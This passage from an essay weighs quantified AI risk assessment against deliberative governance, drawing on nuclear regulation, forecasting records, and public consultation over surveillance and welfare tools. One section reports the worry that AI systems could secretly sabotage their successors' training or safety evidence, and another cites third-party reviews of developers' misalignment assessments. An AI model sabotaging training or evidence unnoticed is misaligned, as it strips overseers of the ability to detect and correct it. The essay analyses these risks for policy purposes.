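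A company that has already spent heavily on an AI model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think setting the limit in advance would stop it from doing so, but they concede that this gives the company a new incentive to produce a low risk estimate. This matters because developers do most of the estimating. GovAI found that Anthropic's Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

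Scenario models also supply the causal pathways that Jasanoff found missing from talk of catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report on the American power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, describes a catastrophic cyberattack as one that causes a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. Whether readers find this scenario far-fetched or worth preventing, they can now say which step seems implausible.

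GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports experts' numerical estimates of the effect of AI that could help people develop worms, programs that spread from one computer to another and, in this scenario, damage data. The experts' median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed such AI was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would help most. Still, a company can weigh a threefold increase in probability against the benefits of a release.

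Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Some people object that a probability of disaster makes the future sound like a matter of chance instead. This is a good objection to a single figure for "the risk from AI", but not to a risk model, because analysts can run the model once for each choice. Anterola and colleagues do this by multiplying expected harm by a factor for the type of release: 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and potentially higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. Their factors are illustrative guesses, but the method includes people's choices in the estimate of risk.

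### The nuclear precedent

Defenders of quantification often cite nuclear power. American regulators once argued that even the worst reactor accident would have effectively no consequences for the public, because physical barriers would contain any release. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core could breach those barriers in a large reactor. From then on regulators had to argue that a severe accident was improbable, and they needed probabilities to do so.

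The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic attempt, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that one technical adviser had wondered at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The doubt was reasonable, as a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. In the invented example above, the same mistake would be reporting a multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2 when the evidence supported only a range of 1.1 to 5. A regulator with a $100 million limit would then have approved the AI model without knowing that it might fail.

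That same year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, but the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk. The accident began with such events, which vindicated that finding, although the analysts had misjudged how sure they could be about the probability of this kind of accident.

But the accident happened even though the warning had been in print for four years. As with the engineers' warnings about Challenger, knowing about the danger did not ensure that anyone acted on it. One accident also could not show whether the study's probabilities were correct, since a rare event may happen early by chance. The commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Across 100 reactors, this means fewer than one a century on average, so checking the benchmark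 against accidents alone could take several lifetimes.

SaferAI argues that the benefits of the study grew over time. Plant operators had to write down previously unstated assumptions, reviewers challenged each one, and the method eventually became the foundation of American nuclear safety regulation. This is a fair reading of the history, but the method is easier to apply to reactors than to AI, because engineers can measure the failure rates of reactor parts and reactor designs do not change every few months. The precedent is stronger support for using risk models to find neglected pathways to harm than for trusting their estimates of total risk.

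### Acting before irreversible harm

Jasanoff wants societies to learn by reflecting together on what went wrong. Some harms would leave little opportunity for this. Anthropic worries that AI systems could sabotage their successors' training, or the evidence about safety, in ways that permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe. It notes that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. It also worries about new biological weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Societies could learn from such a disaster only after it had killed millions, so they need a way to reason about it beforehand.

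The main weakness of this argument is that numbers would be most valuable for the harms that analysts are least able to estimate, because without experience of a harm they also lack data on it. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold and could only list what was missing.

Defenders can answer that a decision may not require much precision. Suppose experts put the annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and a government will accept at most 1 in a million. Every estimate is at least 100 times the limit, so the government can act without resolving the experts' disagreement. This reasoning fails if the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, or if the experts have all overlooked the same thing.

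The need to act early does not by itself require a calculation. OpenAI's precautionary safeguards for ChatGPT agent are one example. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Caution can be enough to start a pause, but a company also has to decide when to end it. An agreed limit on risk and a published estimate to compare with it would let outsiders judge that decision.

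## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

A published estimate helps outsiders judge a developer's decision only if the estimate is roughly right. People can now check some of forecasters' numerical predictions about AI, and the record is mixed.

### Can the numbers support decisions?

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

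Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that scheduled its precautions for 2030 would have been about five years late. If it had instead prepared the precautions in advance and set a test result as the trigger, it could still have used the survey's 1.5% estimate, which did not depend on when AI reached that level.

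It is doubtful that the risk rose fivefold. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. But the AI group did far worse than forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction from 77 forecasters was a 27% success rate with AI.

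These 77 people also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, although AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the panels and the exact questions differed, but the second group does not seem to have believed that a high score on a virology test implied a much higher risk.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a regulator would accept a risk of at most 0.1%, some of these forecasts would justify action and others would not. Waiting will not settle the matter quickly, because a decade without such an epidemic has a 97% chance if the annual risk is 0.3% and an 86% chance if it is 1.5%.

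Other estimates offer limited reassurance. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to produce and use a pathogen. Eleven experts and forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians. But they had seen the paper's argument before responding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate estimates would be.

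### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to score. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

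Todd was more bullish than most but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026.

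Other reviews rated the forecasts more favorably or found the opposite error. Epoch AI looked only at predictions for 2025 and judged the median forecast mostly good. It was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the hacking test that Murray and colleagues use in their models of cyber risk. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

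In these examples, most people underestimated AI's scores on tests, but the biology panel overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. A regulator therefore cannot correct the forecasts by assuming that everything will happen sooner. A risk model needs both test scores and the amount of help AI gives novices, and the help matters more for harm.

### Resilience, and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on such estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence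 would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

Screening customers and orders for synthetic DNA is useful whether the true annual epidemic risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, so the case for it does not depend on an exact probability. It also works against attackers who do not use AI. The institute's experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if the law also required sellers to do this screening and AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass.

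But resilience still requires prediction, because a government has to decide which disasters to prepare for and how much to spend on each. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they reject scenarios in which AI improves suddenly, though they chose not to attach probabilities to their predictions. Todd's scoring supports part of their view, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far. It gives less support to their view of AI's abilities, which have grown much faster than most people expected.

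Defenders of quantification reply that people who avoid numbers still make judgments about likelihood, with the same faults and less chance of correction. In one example of correction, Parry and colleagues told the biology panel's forecasters the trial's results and asked them to forecast again. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably, although seeing one another's forecasts may have caused some of the convergence.

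Anthropic's risk reports are a useful comparison because they mostly rate risk in words. The company's February 2026 report called the risk of catastrophe from models automating research "very low". Evidence of the model's abilities came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It agreed with the rating, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

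METR staff reached a similar verdict in October on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities may not last long, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

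So METR could criticise a judgment expressed in words, without a number, as long as it had the evidence behind the judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator is too friendly to a company. The strongest form of the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people should write down their judgments and evidence where others can check them, and that a number helps because it shows how large a mistake was.

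Companies do not always allow this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so readers have to take many of METR's conclusions on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

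### Does participation change decisions?

People who want the public involved also have to show that public involvement makes a difference. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three American public-sector systems to see what became of public input. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies record input that fits their existing categories and filter out the input that would restrict them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all.

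In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores families for risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation lists the participants as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no affected families listed as participants in any of the documents. Participants discussed whether the tool would collect new data. Affected families who spoke to other researchers raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment. This objection never entered the official record as something the designers had to answer. Jasanoff had warned about this kind of participation, in which officials keep the discussion within their own definition of the problem.

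Detroit police began using facial recognition under a 2017 contract signed without public input or council approval. Residents were able to state their objection at a 2020 hearing, where the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. A council member defended the contract, saying that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended it. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a council vote before the city could deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

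Pandey and Saxena regard the ordinance mainly as another way of absorbing dissent, which understates its value. Years of organising failed to end the contract, but they changed the procedure for the next one, though the exception may badly weaken that procedure.

Oakland went further. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after it considers a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that set the city apart:

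- The law gave the city a binding way to refuse before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was legally independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The city reviewed its use every year.

Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission requested.

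Two researchers coded the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed. Official documents show what an agency wrote down, which may differ from what changed an official's mind. The claim that Oakland's residents had more influence rests largely on the wording of the city's law. A count of the purchases that each city rejected or altered would be better evidence.

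Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for fraud investigation and tried hard to make it fair, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. A council that included welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project, but the city ran a pilot anyway. It abandoned the model after the pilot showed bias and no improvement over caseworkers. The residents had been right to worry, but the city apparently acted on the measurements rather than their objections. If the model had performed well, their objection to the whole idea might have counted for little.

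These cases apply only partly to frontier models. A city buys one tool for a known purpose, and officials can usually identify the people it will affect. A frontier model has millions of users and could harm people in countries where its developer has no office, so it is much harder to decide who should take part in decisions about it. A city that refuses to buy a model also cannot stop the company from releasing it elsewhere.

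Oakland's conditions are still a useful standard for judging the oversight that developers have accepted. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's misalignment review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish does not have the independence that Oakland gave its commission. METR's staff are also technical experts who can tell the public whether a company's evidence is sound, but they do not represent the people who would bear the risk.

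### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even with better forecasts and consultation, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure to meet strict safety thresholds, as nuclear systems do. But they reject thresholds set by companies that build AI or by organisations focused on AI safety. They accuse both of using an arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify looser standards.

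They share the engineers' confidence in risk analysis and Jasanoff's concern that experts make political choices while appearing to do technical work.

The case for quantified risk assessment relies heavily on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should quantify a risk and then leave society to decide whether to accept it. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.

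Starr also distinguished between valuing harm on an individual scale, where disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, and adding up the days, which treats the two as equal. The formula for expected annual harm adds up money in the same way, so it gives one family's ruin the same weight as small losses that add up to the same amount across thousands of people. An analyst who uses the formula has made a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

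Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weaker when they present older thresholds as the product of broad democratic deliberation. Starr based his suggested upper limit for nuclear power on the risks people normally accept in routine living, about 100 deaths a year per million people. But people can live with a risk without agreeing to it. Someone who accepts the danger of driving to work may reasonably refuse an equal danger from a company's AI model, because the benefits go to others.

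Their principle could also produce results they dislike. If the public chose which AI risks to limit, it might put extinction near the top of the list, and experts who consider that risk speculative would have no more right to overrule the public than developers do. Developers can point out that no public body has yet agreed on a general tolerance for AI risk, and that a company's own limit is better than none. This argument justifies a temporary limit, but it does not make the company the right body to set a permanent one.

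### Joining analysis with deliberation

The US National Research Council proposed a way to divide this work in 1996, seven years before Jasanoff's essay. In *Understanding Risk*, it recommended that agencies combine analysis, which uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, with deliberation, in which officials, experts and affected people discuss what matters to them. The public helps shape the questions before the analysis begins and discusses the findings as they arrive.

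In the invented cyberattack example, analysts estimated that an AI model would add $50 million a year in losses, with a range from $5 million to $200 million, and the regulator would tolerate $100 million. Nobody had asked the public whether dollars were the right measure, and doing so could have changed the assessment.

Suppose a public panel learns that a quarter of the successful attacks hit hospitals. The panel decides that delayed treatment matters separately from the financial loss, and that it will tolerate at most one extra hospital attack every ten years. In the analysts' figures, attackers succeeded about once a year without the new AI model, so doubling their success rate adds about one successful attack a year, or one hospital attack every four years. The model met the dollar limit on the central estimate, but it exceeds the panel's limit on hospital attacks.

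The panel's choice also changes what the analysts need to find out. Under the dollar limit, the decision depended on whether the AI model more than tripled the attackers' success rate, so a test that could distinguish a doubling from a fourfold increase was good enough. Under the hospital limit, the decision depends on whether the model raises that rate by more than 40%, which requires a more precise test.

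The analysts might then report that offering the model only to vetted users would cut the added attacks by 70%. The central estimate would fall to about one extra hospital attack every 13 years, which meets the limit, but the high estimate would still be one every three or four years. The panel then has to decide how confident it needs to be that the limit will be met. Some members may want to wait for better evidence, while others may think the model's benefits to hospitals justify the risk. The analysts can describe the probable downsides of each choice, but if the members cannot agree, a body with legal authority still has to choose.

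Repeating this for every new model would be slow, but it may not be necessary. People's views about attacks on hospitals probably change more slowly than AI does, so a panel could set the limits in advance and revisit them every year or two, while analysts produce new estimates for each release.
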